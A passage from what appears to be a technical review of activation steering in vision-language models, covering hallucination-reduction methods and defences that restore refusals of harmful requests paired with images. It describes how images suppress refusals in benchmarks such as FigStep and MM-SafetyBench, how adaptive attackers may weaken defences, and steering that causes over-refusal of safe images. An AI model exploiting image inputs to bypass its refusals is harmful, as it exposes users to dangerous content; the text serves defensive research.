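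| InstructBLIP, both | 43.4% | 11.8% | 70.1% | 105.8 |

Each vector helps on its own, and the two together help more. Captions became about 8% shorter, while recall barely changed. Average accuracy on POPE rose from 79.8% to 86.5% in LLaVA-1.5, from 76.3% to 81.8% in InstructBLIP and from 83.5% to 85.2% in Qwen-VL. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 harder questions about images, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 51% of its answers, down from 62%. The textual vector also made generated words attend more to the image tokens and less to earlier text, which is a plausible reason for the improvement.

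Liu and colleagues used low strengths for captions (α = 0.2 and β = 0.4) to keep the length similar, and set both to 0.9 in all other experiments. They tested only for hallucination, so their results don't show how VTI affects other abilities. They also did not compare its vectors with random ones.

### Removing directions instead of adding them

*Nullu* (2024) also starts from pairs of faithful and hallucinated captions, but it looks for several directions that together separate them. It ablates the space they span, called the HalluSpace. Because the ablation is the same for every input, the method stores it in the model's weights. This adds no computation at inference time, but the edit is no longer purely temporary. *Nullu* also tests whether differences from new test samples point into the HalluSpace more than random vectors do.

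In *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) edit one object at a time. They apply the logit lens to the image tokens and find that real objects usually receive a higher probability than hallucinated ones. If an object named in the caption has a low probability, they take the model's hidden state for the object's name as a direction and ablate it from the image tokens. These edits reduced hallucinated objects on COCO by up to 25.7%. The method makes a narrower change than VTI, but it depends on detecting the false object first. Injecting an object's direction instead can make a model describe something that is not there.

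### Side effects on length, wording and ability

*REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested VTI on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a stronger model than those in the original study. With captions limited to 64 tokens, VTI lowered CHAIR-S from 14.0% to 9.0%, but the MM-Vet score fell from 70.18 to 56.38. Within MM-Vet, the writing score fell from 59.00 to 37.75 and the knowledge score from 58.57 to 39.88, while the mathematics score rose slightly. MM-Vet scores fell less for LLaVA-1.5 (from 35.92 to 32.94) and LLaVA-NeXT (from 46.97 to 43.44). The right steering strength varies between models, so some of the damage in Qwen2.5-VL may come from steering it too strongly.

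The benefit was also less certain than the damage. The test used 100 images, so the improvement at 64 tokens is a difference of five captions, which chance could explain. The improvement disappeared with longer captions. The table gives CHAIR-S, with CHAIR-I in brackets, and includes REVIS, the method that Wu, Shi and colleagues propose.

| Token limit | No steering | VTI | REVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
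| 64 | 14% (6.4%) | 9% (3.9%) | 7% (3.4%) |
| 128 | 28% (8.2%) | 24% (6.4%) | 20% (7.4%) |
| 512 | 31% (8.1%) | 35% (7.5%) | 25% (8.2%) |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, examined how VTI changes the captions themselves. In LLaVA-1.5, stronger steering led to fewer hallucinations and steadily shorter captions. A caption ends when the model chooses a special end-of-text token, so the researchers measured how close the model was to choosing it at each step:

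margin = highest score of any other token − score of the end-of-text token

The margin is the score of the best next word minus the score of the end-of-text token. If those scores are 12 and 9, the margin is 3, and the model stops when the margin falls below 0. Zhang, Wang and colleagues made the model follow the same captions with and without VTI, so that differences in wording could not affect the comparison. The margin was lower with VTI throughout, so the vector brings the model closer to stopping at every point, whether or not the next object would be false.

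On 1,000 COCO images, VTI shortened LLaVA-1.5's captions from 98.7 to 80.3 words and lowered CHAIR-S from 48.8% to 40.7%. CHAIR-I fell only from 13.4% to 12.0%. Recall fell from 77.7% to 75.1%, so the missing fifth of the text had named few additional real objects. The shorter captions may be better for some users, but they are not evidence that the model recognizes objects more accurately.

Nullu has a different side effect, making common words less frequent and rare words more frequent while hardly changing the length of captions. More varied wording can make a description more specific than the image allows, though it isn't necessarily worse. In one example, the model with Nullu gave the wrong time for a clock. Nullu reduced hallucination modestly, from 48.8% to 44.8% on CHAIR-S and from 13.4% to 13.0% on CHAIR-I.

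### Three ways to make the edit more selective

The three replies from 2026 share the view that these vectors mix hallucination with other properties, but each changes a different part of the method.

REVIS changes the vector after computing it. Wu, Shi and colleagues first measure what the image contributes to the hidden state at the end of a true caption:

v(raw) = mean[h(image, true caption) − h(no image, true caption)]

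Adding this vector worked at low strengths. Above a strength of about 0.5, performance deteriorated quickly, and at about 0.7 the model produced endless repetition or no text. CHAIR fell to zero there, which shows how misleading the score can be on its own. The researchers blame the language prior, the model's tendency to guess from what usually appears in text. They represent it with a second vector:

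v(prior) = mean[h(no image, hallucinated caption) − h(no image, refusal)]

The refusals are sentences such as "I don't see any image here." In deep layers, v(raw) and v(prior) point in similar directions, so adding v(raw) also strengthens guessing. REVIS removes the overlap by subtracting the component of v(raw) that lies along v(prior). If v(raw) is (2, 2, 1) and v(prior) is (0, 2, 0), this leaves (2, 0, 1). REVIS adds the result at a single late layer, and only when a reading suggests that the model is relying less on the image.

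In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, REVIS lowered CHAIR-S from 31% to 25% and raised MM-Vet from 70.18 to 72.16. In LLaVA-1.5, it lowered CHAIR-S from 54% to 30% but also lowered MM-Vet from 35.92 to 33.53. CHAIR-S fell from 52% to 46% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, with almost no change on MM-Vet, but only from 45% to 43% in the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. The choice of layer was critical, since steering LLaVA-1.5 one layer later tripled CHAIR-I to 47.8% and reduced MM-Vet to 12.29.

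MESA, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, derives its steering vector from a different contrast. Masking or blurring an image makes a model guess, but also changes the model's wording and when it stops. MESA instead trains a small network to make limited changes to the image tokens, with two objectives. The first is to make the model's next-token probabilities resemble those it produces with noisy, masked, blurred or shuffled images, or with no image. The second is to keep the original probabilities for likely tokens other than the top few, where the researchers expect hallucinations to arise. The steering vector is the main direction of the difference between the original and changed hidden states.

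In LLaVA-1.5, MESA lowered CHAIR-S from 48.8% to 31.0% and CHAIR-I from 13.4% to 8.6%. Recall fell from 77.7% to 75.8%, and captions shortened from 98.7 to 93.5 words. In Qwen-VL, CHAIR-S fell from 38.7% to 29.0% and CHAIR-I from 14.3% to 8.2%, while recall stayed the same and captions became slightly longer. The end-of-text margin and word frequencies stayed close to those of the unsteered model.

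The reduction in hallucination is better supported than the explanation that the vector works mainly by isolating hallucination. When the researchers trained the network with only one objective at a time, the preservation objective lowered CHAIR-S to 41.6%, while the hallucination objective lowered it only to 46.4%. If the explanation were right, we would expect the hallucination objective to lower it more.

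Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, change the time and place of the edit. They argue that steering during generation comes too late, because one false object can lead the model to invent others. Their method, PTI, edits the keys and values that the model stores during the prefill. Every token has a key k, which determines how much attention later tokens pay to it, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. When the model generates a word, each attention head compares the current token's query vector q with the stored keys:

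attention weight ∝ exp(q·k/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The head then adds up the stored values in proportion to these weights.

To find the visual directions, PTI uses COCO's object outlines to make one image with only the objects and another with only the background. It subtracts the background image's keys and values from those of the object image, then averages the differences over image tokens and 100 examples. The textual directions come from the object words in a caption and from the remaining words. Before generation, PTI adds the visual directions to all image tokens and the textual ones to the last text token. It makes no further edits, so it takes almost no extra time.

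Adding the same vector s to every image token's key has a simple consequence:

q·(k + s) = q·k + q·s

For a given query, the edit to the keys changes the attention score of every image token by the same amount. It can therefore move attention from text to image, but by itself it doesn't favour objects over the background. Zhang, Sun and colleagues observed both more attention to the image and a shift towards objects. That shift may come from a normalisation step after the edit or from changes in later layers.

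PTI produced the largest reductions of the three. In LLaVA-1.5, it lowered CHAIR-S from 47.4% to 15.4% and CHAIR-I from 13.7% to 5.4%. VTI lowered them to 35.4% and 11.8% in the same test. PTI also lowered CHAIR-S from 39.6% to 20.6% in Qwen-VL-Chat and from 25.8% to 19.2% in DeepSeek-VL-Chat.

With steering, LLaVA-1.5's F1 score fell from 75.3% to 72.7%. This F1 combines the accuracy of the objects mentioned with recall, and accuracy improved, so recall must have fallen. If the accuracy is 1 − CHAIR-I, recall fell from roughly 67% to 59%. With only the visual directions, F1 fell further, to 70.3%. In one published example, the caption with PTI for a picture of a cat on a desk describes only the cat and the desk, omitting the keyboard, books, television and refrigerator mentioned in the original caption.

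### Models with discrete image tokens

The models discussed so far represent image patches as continuous vectors. Some newer models replace each patch with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook, so that the language model can treat images and words alike. Hegde, Liu and colleagues tested a version of VTI on one of these models, VILA-U, in *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026). They computed the steering direction from clean and corrupted inputs and added it at every layer of the language model.

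VILA-U answers "yes" to 81% of the questions in POPE, regardless of the image. The researchers compared VTI with two other interventions. One sets the attention output of an early layer to zero. The other, DoLa, doesn't change the hidden states but adjusts the word scores by comparing an early layer with a late one.

| Intervention on VILA-U | POPE accuracy | AMBER accuracy | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|
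| None | 61.9% | 39.7% | 10.3% |
| VTI | 70.2% | 69.9% | not reported |
| No attention output at layer 0 | 66.1% | 56.6% | 7.1% |
| No attention output at layer 1 | 73.5% | 63.1% | not reported |
| DoLa | 79.4% | 79.5% | 9.9% |

Much of VTI's 30-point gain on AMBER could come from making VILA-U answer "yes" less often, because the correct answer to most of AMBER's yes-or-no questions is "no". Lumina-mGPT, a related model that almost never answers "yes" to POPE's questions, scores 66.3% on AMBER. In a more extreme case, removing the attention output of the first layer of Anole, another model with discrete tokens, raised its AMBER accuracy by 15.6 points, although the model then produced only blank text when prompted to write freely.

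Better yes-or-no answers also don't guarantee better captions. DoLa had the highest accuracy on both sets of questions but hardly changed CHAIR-I. Hegde and colleagues did not report caption results for VTI, so its effect on captions in these models is unknown. A direction from one model is unlikely to help another, since the cosine similarity between VTI directions for different models was at most 0.054.

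### Which gains survive?

Hegde and colleagues ran the most direct control for length. Removing the attention output of VILA-U's first layer shortened captions from 158 to 78 words, so they cut each original caption to the length of the edited model's caption for the same image and scored it again. Cutting alone lowered CHAIR-I from 10.3% to 9.5%, while the edited model's captions scored 7.1%, so brevity accounted for about a quarter of the improvement.

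For other methods, the average length allows a rough estimate. If false objects are spread evenly through the text, shortening captions from L to L′ words changes CHAIR-S from C to

1 − (1 − C)^(L′/L)

For VTI in the test by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, this gives 1 − 0.512^0.81, or 42%. The table's last column shows this estimate for each case.

| Method and model | Length | CHAIR-S | Expected from length alone |
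|---|---|---|---|
| VTI, LLaVA-1.5, original study | 102.2 to 93.8 | 51.0% to 35.8% | 48% |
| VTI, InstructBLIP, original study | 115.3 to 105.8 | 54.0% to 43.4% | 51% |
| VTI, LLaVA-1.5, later test | 98.7 to 80.3 | 48.8% to 40.7% | 42% |
| VTI, Qwen-VL, later test | 82.4 to 70.1 | 38.7% to 31.4% | 34% |
| Nullu, LLaVA-1.5 | 98.7 to 97.8 | 48.8% to 44.8% | 48% |
| Nullu, Qwen-VL | 82.4 to 81.0 | 38.7% to 34.2% | 38% |
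| MESA, LLaVA-1.5 | 98.7 to 93.5 | 48.8% to 31.0% | 47% |
| MESA, Qwen-VL | 82.4 to 83.7 | 38.7% to 29.0% | 39% |

False objects tend to come late in a caption, so the true effect of length is probably larger than the estimate. Even so, MESA's gains are much too large for length to explain. Nullu's gains are small but also mostly independent of length. For VTI, how much length explains depends on the study. At the steering strengths Liu and colleagues chose to preserve length, most of the improvement remains after accounting for length. In the later test, shorter captions could account for nearly all of the improvement in LLaVA-1.5 and more than half in Qwen-VL.

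The same formula gives the caption length at which shortening alone would explain the gains from PTI and REVIS. For PTI, LLaVA-1.5's captions would have to be about a quarter of their original length. The published PTI captions are longer than that, so much of the gain is probably real, though it comes with lower recall. For REVIS in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, captions only 22% shorter would be enough. That gain is doubtful, because CHAIR-I did not improve at 512 tokens and, in a published pair of captions, the steered one is about a quarter shorter. For REVIS in LLaVA-1.5, captions would have to be less than half their original length.

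The methods rank differently on general ability. REVIS has the best evidence, since it preserved or improved the MM-Vet score in three of the four models tested, all except LLaVA-1.5. VTI lowered the score in all three models where Wu, Shi and colleagues measured it. The main evaluations of MESA and PTI focus on hallucination and include no test as broad as MM-Vet. MESA has the strongest evidence for reducing false objects while keeping length and recall similar, but its effect on knowledge, reading and mathematics remains to be measured. None of the main comparisons includes a random vector of equal size, so it is unclear how much of each gain depends on the chosen direction.

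## Can a direction make a model refuse harmful requests that come with images?

Some VLMs refuse a harmful request in plain text but answer it when it comes with an image. Steering can restore many of these refusals. But the best direction differs between models, and the size of the improvement depends heavily on how researchers count refusals.

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful written requests, to measure the problem. Each request comes with a harmless photograph that the model doesn't need in order to answer. The table gives the share of answers that another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rated unsafe.

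| Model | Text only | Text and caption | Text and photograph | Text and blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.9% | 5.5% | 61.5% | 56.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7% | 1.3% | 31.8% | 38.5% |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.1% | 5.3% | 57.1% | 52.4% |

A blank image weakens refusal about as much as a photograph does, so the content of the image is not the main cause. Liu, Shang and colleagues attribute the effect to how developers build VLMs. The language model learned to refuse from text, and adding an image moves its hidden states away from those that text produced during that training.

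### Undoing the shift

Their method, CMRM (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation), measures this movement and reverses it. It runs a request once as text and once with a meaningless image, and takes the difference between the hidden states of the last token at every layer. It then adds this difference to the hidden state for the real image:

h′ = h(text, image) + α[h(text) − h(text, blank image)]

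Suppose a blank image moves a hidden state from (1, 4, 0) to (3, 1, 0). The correction at α = 1 is (−2, 3, 0). If the real photograph gives (4, 1, 2), adding the correction gives (2, 4, 2), which keeps the third number, contributed only by the photograph.

CMRM can compute the difference for each request, which takes extra runs of the model. It can also use principal component analysis to find the main direction of the differences over many requests, then apply that direction to every input. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the fixed direction lowered the share of unsafe answers on VLSafe from 61.5% to 5.4%, and the per-request differences lowered it to 3.2%. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 68.0% to about 66% with either version. The edit has to cover nearly the whole network. When the researchers limited it to layers 5 to 24, 16.9% of the answers were unsafe.

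VLSafe suits CMRM especially well because its requests are harmful even without the image. CMRM moves the hidden state back towards its text-only position, which restores the refusal the model would have given to the text alone. But if the image shows what the request is about, the text alone may be harmless, and then CMRM has no refusal to restore.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, deal with this case by replacing the image with a caption. Their method, ShiftDC (Activation Shift Disentanglement and Calibration), works as follows:

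1. In advance, compute a safety direction s, the average hidden state for harmless requests minus the average for harmful ones. Both groups have captions instead of images. Here s has length 1.
2. For a new request, have the model describe the image, then run the request again with this description in place of the image.
3. Subtract the two hidden states to obtain the shift that the image causes: m = h(image) − h(caption).
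4. Remove only the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction: h′ = h(image) − (m·s)s.

If s is (0, 1, 0), h(image) is (3, 2, 1) and h(caption) is (1, −1, 1), then m is (2, 3, 0) and the corrected state h′ is (3, −1, 1). Its reading along s is −1, the same as with the caption, while the other two numbers still come from the image. Because h′·s always equals h(caption)·s, the caption determines the safety reading. If the caption leaves out a hazard, ShiftDC cannot restore it.

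This direction was chosen because adding an image makes the model represent requests as safer than they are. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a linear classifier trained on text requests was about 90% accurate in the middle layers, but when the same kind of request came with an image, it labelled about 70% of the harmful ones as safe. Even a classifier trained on inputs with images was only about 65% accurate. When attacks succeeded, the shift in activations from adding the image had a cosine above 0.7 with the safety direction, compared with less than 0.2 when they failed. HiddenDetect separates harmful from harmless inputs much better than these classifiers, but its harmful and harmless test images also differ in appearance.

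Zou, Kang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShiftDC lowered the success rate from 62.4% to 8.5% on the FigStep benchmark, and from 69.3% to 39.7% on the OCR format of MM-SafetyBench. The score on MM-Vet, the test of general ability, fell only from 30.5 to 30.4.

The 39.7% is an average over 13 kinds of request, and the success rate fell much more for some kinds than for others. For the eight kinds that the main results list separately, such as fraud and malware, it fell from about 53% to 10%. If the average gives all 13 kinds equal weight, the rate for the other five must have fallen only from about 96% to 88%. By the same calculation, LLaVA answered about 92% of those requests when they came as text, so there were few refusals that an image could have suppressed and ShiftDC could restore.

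### Removing the shift altogether

CMRM depends on the right strength, because an image moves some inputs further than others. In *Two Birds, One Projection*, Han, Seol and colleagues (2026) avoid the choice by using ablation, which adapts to each input. Their method, TBOP, takes the same differences between text with a blank image and text alone. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, finds the 32 main directions of these differences. TBOP then removes all 32 from the hidden state of the last prompt token, after the last layer:

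h′ = h − VVᵀh

The columns of V are the 32 directions, which are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, so the formula ablates each one in the usual way. It doesn't require a second run.

Han and colleagues argue that the shift harms both safety and ordinary performance, so a defence that removes it can improve safety without reducing ordinary performance. Their results for LLaVA-1.6-7B fit this argument. The first two columns show the share of answers that Llama Guard 4, a model trained to judge safety, classified as harmful.

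| Defence | MM-SafetyBench | HADES | MM-Vet | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 39.1% | 41.9 | 57.2% |
| CMRM | 25.0% | 32.3% | 41.1 | not reported |
| TBOP | 5.1% | 5.5% | 44.0 | 63.1% |

One of the paper's tests weakens the explanation. The 32 directions come from a mixture of harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench and ordinary questions in the MME benchmark. Directions from the ordinary questions alone reduced the share of harmful answers on MM-SafetyBench only from 38.6% to 36.5%, while directions from the harmful requests alone reduced it to 7.1%. If a blank image had the same effect on every input, directions from either source should have worked.

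The layer may explain the difference. After the last layer, a hidden state mostly encodes the next word. Adding a blank image to a harmful request probably changes that state partly by switching the next word from the start of a refusal to the start of an answer. Ordinary questions can't supply this change. Also, editing the last prompt token at this depth can directly change only the first word of the response, and the rest follows from that word. The researchers did not test whether removing 32 random directions would have a similar effect.

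### A common test with a random control

Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, compared five defences under the same conditions. They used five models and edited each at an early, a middle and a late layer, which gives 15 combinations. The defences were:

- the image shift, which is the average difference between hidden states with a harmless image and without one
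- a "CMRM-like" direction, which is the difference in means between text requests that the model answered and those that it refused
- a "ShiftDC-like" direction, which is the average shift from attack images minus the average shift from harmless images
- an instruction in the prompt to ignore the image
- a random direction.

The audit's labels are misleading. The original CMRM reverses the shift between text and image, so the image shift resembles it more closely than the "CMRM-like" direction does. The original ShiftDC corrects each input along a safety direction from text. The audit therefore tests directions and does not rank the published methods.

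Each defence except the prompt subtracts a vector at one layer:

h′ = h − ‖Δ‖v

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and ‖Δ‖ is the distance that a harmless image moves the hidden state of that request. All four vectors have the same size, so any difference in their effects must come from their directions. The test requests came from FigStep, HADES, JailBreakV and MM-SafetyBench, and the researchers used only those that the model refused without an image. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a typical refusal phrase.

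On LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 16, the refusal rate was 0.159 with the attack images. Subtracting the image shift raised it to 0.619, while subtracting the random direction left it at 0.159. This is unusually clear evidence that the direction matters, but 0.619 is the highest of three measurements. The same edit raised the rate only to 0.349 in the run that compared all five defences, and from 0.100 to 0.325 in a test of different strengths.

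The image shift beat the random direction by a statistically significant margin in 13 of the 15 combinations, or 11 after correcting for multiple comparisons. The two that fell short before the correction were both at early layers. In every model, the shift worked better at later layers, with refusal rising by 6 to 29 percentage points at the early layer and by 54 to 79 at the late one.

No defence performed best in every case. The table shows refusal rates from the run that compared all five, at the latest layer tested in each model. The prompt is the more emphatic of two versions.

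| Model | No defence | Image shift | CMRM-like | ShiftDC-like | Prompt | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5% | 52.3% | 33.8% | 70.8% | 27.7% | 15.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 21.5% | 36.9% | 47.7% | 76.9% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3% | 64.6% | 44.6% | 50.8% | 66.2% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 52.1% | 89.6% | 47.9% | 22.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 21.3% | 74.5% | 68.1% | 53.2% | 76.6% | 23.4% |

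Averaged over all 15 combinations, the sentence in the prompt raised refusal by 26.7 percentage points, the ShiftDC-like direction by 25.9 and the image shift by 21.9. A sentence in the prompt is therefore worth trying first, even for an operator who can edit hidden states.

Yin and colleagues recommend the image shift for Pixtral because the prompt lowered accuracy by about 4 points on multiple-choice questions about Chinese culture. But on a larger set of English questions, the prompt didn't reduce accuracy, while the image shift lowered it by up to 2.6 points. The image shift and the CMRM-like direction have exactly the same accuracy in all 30 utility measurements, although they are clearly different vectors and produce different refusal rates. The researchers may have tested one vector twice by mistake. Multiple-choice accuracy is also a weak test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless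 requests, because it doesn't cover open-ended requests.

### How much refusal was missing?

The measured increase in refusal depends more on how refusals are counted than on which direction is used. Yin and colleagues rescored the responses with Llama 3.1 8B as a judge. The image shift still raised refusal in 14 of the 15 combinations, and raised it more than the random direction did in 13. But the average increase was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 when refusals were counted by keyword.

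The judge also counted evasive answers as refusals, even when they contained no standard refusal phrase. Before any defence, the models already refused 81% to 95% of the requests with attack images by the judge's count, compared with 11% to 32% by keyword. If the judge is right, images did much less harm than the keyword scores suggest, and part of steering's effect is to restore the wording of a refusal. The keyword scores are closer to the truth if the judge counts too many answers as refusals. The two methods agreed on only 43% of responses, so neither is a reliable measure of harm. The same doubt applies to the ShiftDC results, which also rely on keywords.

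### Do safety directions transfer between models?

Within a model, adding an image moved the hidden states of every request in roughly the same direction, in all 15 combinations. Harmless and attack images moved them in similar directions, with a cosine of at least 0.75. On LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 16, the attack images moved them further.

The image shift also overlaps with the direction from refusal to compliance in text. The cosine between the two was positive in all 15 combinations and averaged 0.35, far higher than for random vectors. This supports the idea that images push a model towards answering. But at a cosine of 0.35, this direction accounts for only about 12% of the shift's squared length, so most of the shift lies in other directions.

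The vectors did not transfer between models. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B both have hidden states of 5,120 numbers, so a vector from one can be used in the other. But their image shifts were almost perpendicular, with cosines between 0.007 and 0.038. LLaVA refused 40% of requests with or without Pixtral's vector. LLaVA's vector lowered Pixtral's refusal rate at all three layers. At layer 20, the rate fell from 15% to 10%, whereas Pixtral's own vector raised it to 75%. Each test used only 20 requests, but the results were consistent.

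Unlike HalluWord, the audit did not first fit a linear map between the models, so this failure does not show that they represent safety differently. In any case, finding a new direction takes only 50 to 97 requests with harmless images and a few minutes on one graphics processor.

### Borrowing refusal from text

A refusal direction is even easier to obtain from text, because harmful text is much easier to collect than harmful images. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether such a direction works on images in newer models. At first it often failed. At layer 10 of Gemma 3, for example, strengthening the direction made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images.

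The reason was that all images, safe or not, had a high reading on the refusal direction. Zou, Kang and colleagues found that images move hidden states towards the safe side, but the two findings may be compatible because the studies measured from different starting points. Zou, Kang and colleagues measured the change from a caption to an image, whereas D'Incà and colleagues measured from zero, which is arbitrary. A large component that all images share can give every image a positive reading, whatever its content. The two studies also used different models.

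Their solution, MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), has five parts.

1. **The direction.** Take 100 harmful and 100 harmless text requests, and keep the harmful ones that the model refuses and the harmless ones that it answers. The refusal direction d is the difference in means between the two groups at the last prompt token, scaled to length 1.
2. **Re-centring.** Run the model on 128 plain images in random colours and average the hidden states. This average, μ, represents what images have in common. Subtract it before taking a reading.
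3. **A one-sided gate.** Steer only if the reading (h − μ)·d is positive.
4. **A bounded strength.** Calculate the distance r from the re-centred hidden state to the nearer of two points, the average refused request and the average answered request. Move the hidden state by this distance: h′ = h + rd.
5. **The layer.** Score every layer on text alone and use the best one. The score is higher if a second set of requests gives a similar direction, if the two groups are easy to separate, and if harmless requests lie well on the harmless side.

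Suppose d is (1, 0, 0) and μ is (4, 2, 1). A safe image with the hidden state (3, 5, 1) has a reading of 3 before re-centring, so a method without that step would push it towards refusal. Subtracting μ changes the reading to −1, and MARS leaves the state alone. An unsafe image at (5, 5, 1) becomes (1, 3, 0) after re-centring, with a reading of 1. If the average refused request is at (5, 0, 0) and the average answered one is at (−5, 0, 0), the refused average is nearer to the re-centred state, at a distance of 5. MARS then adds 5d to the original state, which gives (10, 5, 1).

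The gate is a simple form of risk-adaptive steering, in which the apparent danger of an input determines how the system intervenes. The gate is either on or off, and the strength of the push depends on r, not on the reading. A harmless image with a reading just above zero therefore receives the full push, and the model may refuse it outright.

D'Incà and colleagues tested MARS on ViSU, a set of 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images that the models had to caption. MMMU tests university-level knowledge and reasoning with images. Each cell gives the result without MARS, then with it.

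| Model | Safe images refused | Unsafe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% to 1.3% | 18.2% to 43.3% | 39.8% to 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% to 7.3% | 0.2% to 68.1% | 50.1% to 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5% to 10.3% | 11.2% to 70.4% | 51.3% to 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% to 2.2% | 14.2% to 78.5% | 50.8% to 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% to 0.6% | 22.9% to 51.1% | 50.8% to 38.2% |

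The method worked best on Qwen3-VL. On Qwen3.5, checking only for refusals of safe images would have missed a side effect. The model refused almost none of them, but it lost a quarter of its accuracy on MMMU, and its score on the harder MMMU-Pro fell from 35.6% to 24.5%. D'Incà and colleagues describe this as modest over-refusal, which understates the loss.

Re-centring is essential in some models. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images and InternVL 63.9%, but Qwen3-VL only 14.8%. Eight coloured images worked nearly as well as 128. The choice of layer matters just as much, since steering every layer reduced the refusal of unsafe images to below 1% in Gemma 3 and Molmo2. Removing the gate hardly affected refusal but lowered MMMU-Pro scores by about half a point to two points.

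Refusing to caption an unsafe image differs somewhat from refusing a harmful request, because a description of a violent scene may be useful. On HADES, which is closer to the original problem, MARS raised refusal from 62.0% to 98.3% in Qwen3-VL and from 16.7% to 88.3% in InternVL. These refusal rates are again based on keywords. The share of responses that Llama Guard classified as safe rose from 92.0% to 99.6% in Qwen3-VL and from 62.6% to 79.8% in InternVL. InternVL's refusal rate with MARS is higher than its safety rate, so at least 8.5% of its responses contained a refusal phrase but were still classified as unsafe.

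The text direction also worked on video in some models. On Video-SafetyBench, refusal rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL. The direction extracted from LLaVA-1.5 was useful even though that model refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text requests. With MARS, its refusal rate rose by 32 percentage points on HADES and 28 on ViSU. D'Incà and colleagues did not compare the refusal direction with a random one, so it isn't certain how much of the effect is specific to the refusal direction.

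### Where the safety judgement forms

All these methods assume that the hidden states they edit already represent the danger. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, traced how this representation forms. They built pairs of inputs, each combining an image and a request that are harmless separately but may be dangerous together. For example, "Can I cross now?" is safe when the traffic light in the image is green and unsafe when it is red. In 60 pairs, the two inputs differ only in a small region of the image, and in 57 others, only in one word of the request. They asked three models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, whether each combination was safe. For the image pairs, they also asked whether the model saw the detail that had changed.

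The models classified 78 unsafe images as safe. In 61 of these cases, they correctly answered the question about the hazardous detail, so they had detected the detail but did not identify it as a hazard.

To find where the judgement forms, the researchers copied hidden states from the safe run into the unsafe run, a technique called activation patching. If P is the probability that the model calls the input safe, the effect is

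recovery = (P(patched) − P(unsafe)) / (P(safe) − P(unsafe))

If P is 0.1 for the unsafe input, 0.9 for the safe one and 0.7 after patching, recovery is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. Patching the tokens for the changed word or image region had the largest effect in early layers, while in middle layers the text tokens after them mattered most. Patching the last token alone restored almost the whole judgement from layer 45 of 64 onward in Qwen2.5-VL, layer 19 of 28 in InternVL3 and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma-3. These starting layers were nearly the same for changes in text and in images.

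At that layer, one direction largely determines the judgement. The versions from text pairs and image pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.92, and each changed judgements in the other kind of pair. Ablating the direction in the surrounding five layers left at most 28% of the difference between safe and unsafe inputs, while ablating random directions left 92% or more. The direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that separates the words "Yes" and "No", so it represents more than the answer word.

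This helps explain why a refusal direction from text can work on images at all, and perhaps why later layers worked better in the audit. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the judgement reaches the last token about 70% of the way through the network. In the audit, the image shift raised refusal in Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 23 percentage points when applied halfway through the network and by 62 points when applied three quarters of the way through. However, the tracing covered yes-or-no judgements, not refusals.

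It also points to a limit on steering. For hazards that the models missed despite seeing them, the text after the image moved only 9% to 20% as far towards "unsafe" as in pairs that the models judged correctly. When the question was about the detail itself, the figure was 75% to 85%. Little information about the hazard had therefore reached the last token, where MARS takes its reading. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues intervened earlier, strengthening the attention from the text to the image tokens that pushed it most towards "unsafe". This recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards, while none of the alternatives, including steering the hidden state towards "unsafe", recovered more than 18.

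### Attackers who adapt

A high refusal rate on a fixed benchmark is weak evidence that a defence will work against an attacker who adapts to it. Yin and colleagues assume an attacker who does not adapt and knows neither the direction nor the layer. They expect that an attacker with this knowledge could weaken the defence, but leave testing this to future work. *SteerProbe* (2026) tested three steering defences on harmful requests presented in different ways, and each defence allowed more harmful responses for some of these presentations.

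## Can writing a direction change what a model says it sees?

Steering along the direction for an object or a colour can change what a VLM reports about an unchanged image, just as steering along a refusal direction changes whether it answers a request. Savietto and colleagues, for example, made Qwen2.5-VL describe a red rose as blue in otherwise normal text. Such an answer doesn't show whether the edit altered the model's representation of the rose or only the word it produced at the end.

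### Swapping one concept for another

To swap concept A for concept B, Savietto and colleagues remove the component of the hidden state along A and add the same amount along B:

h′ = h − (h·v)v + (h·v)w

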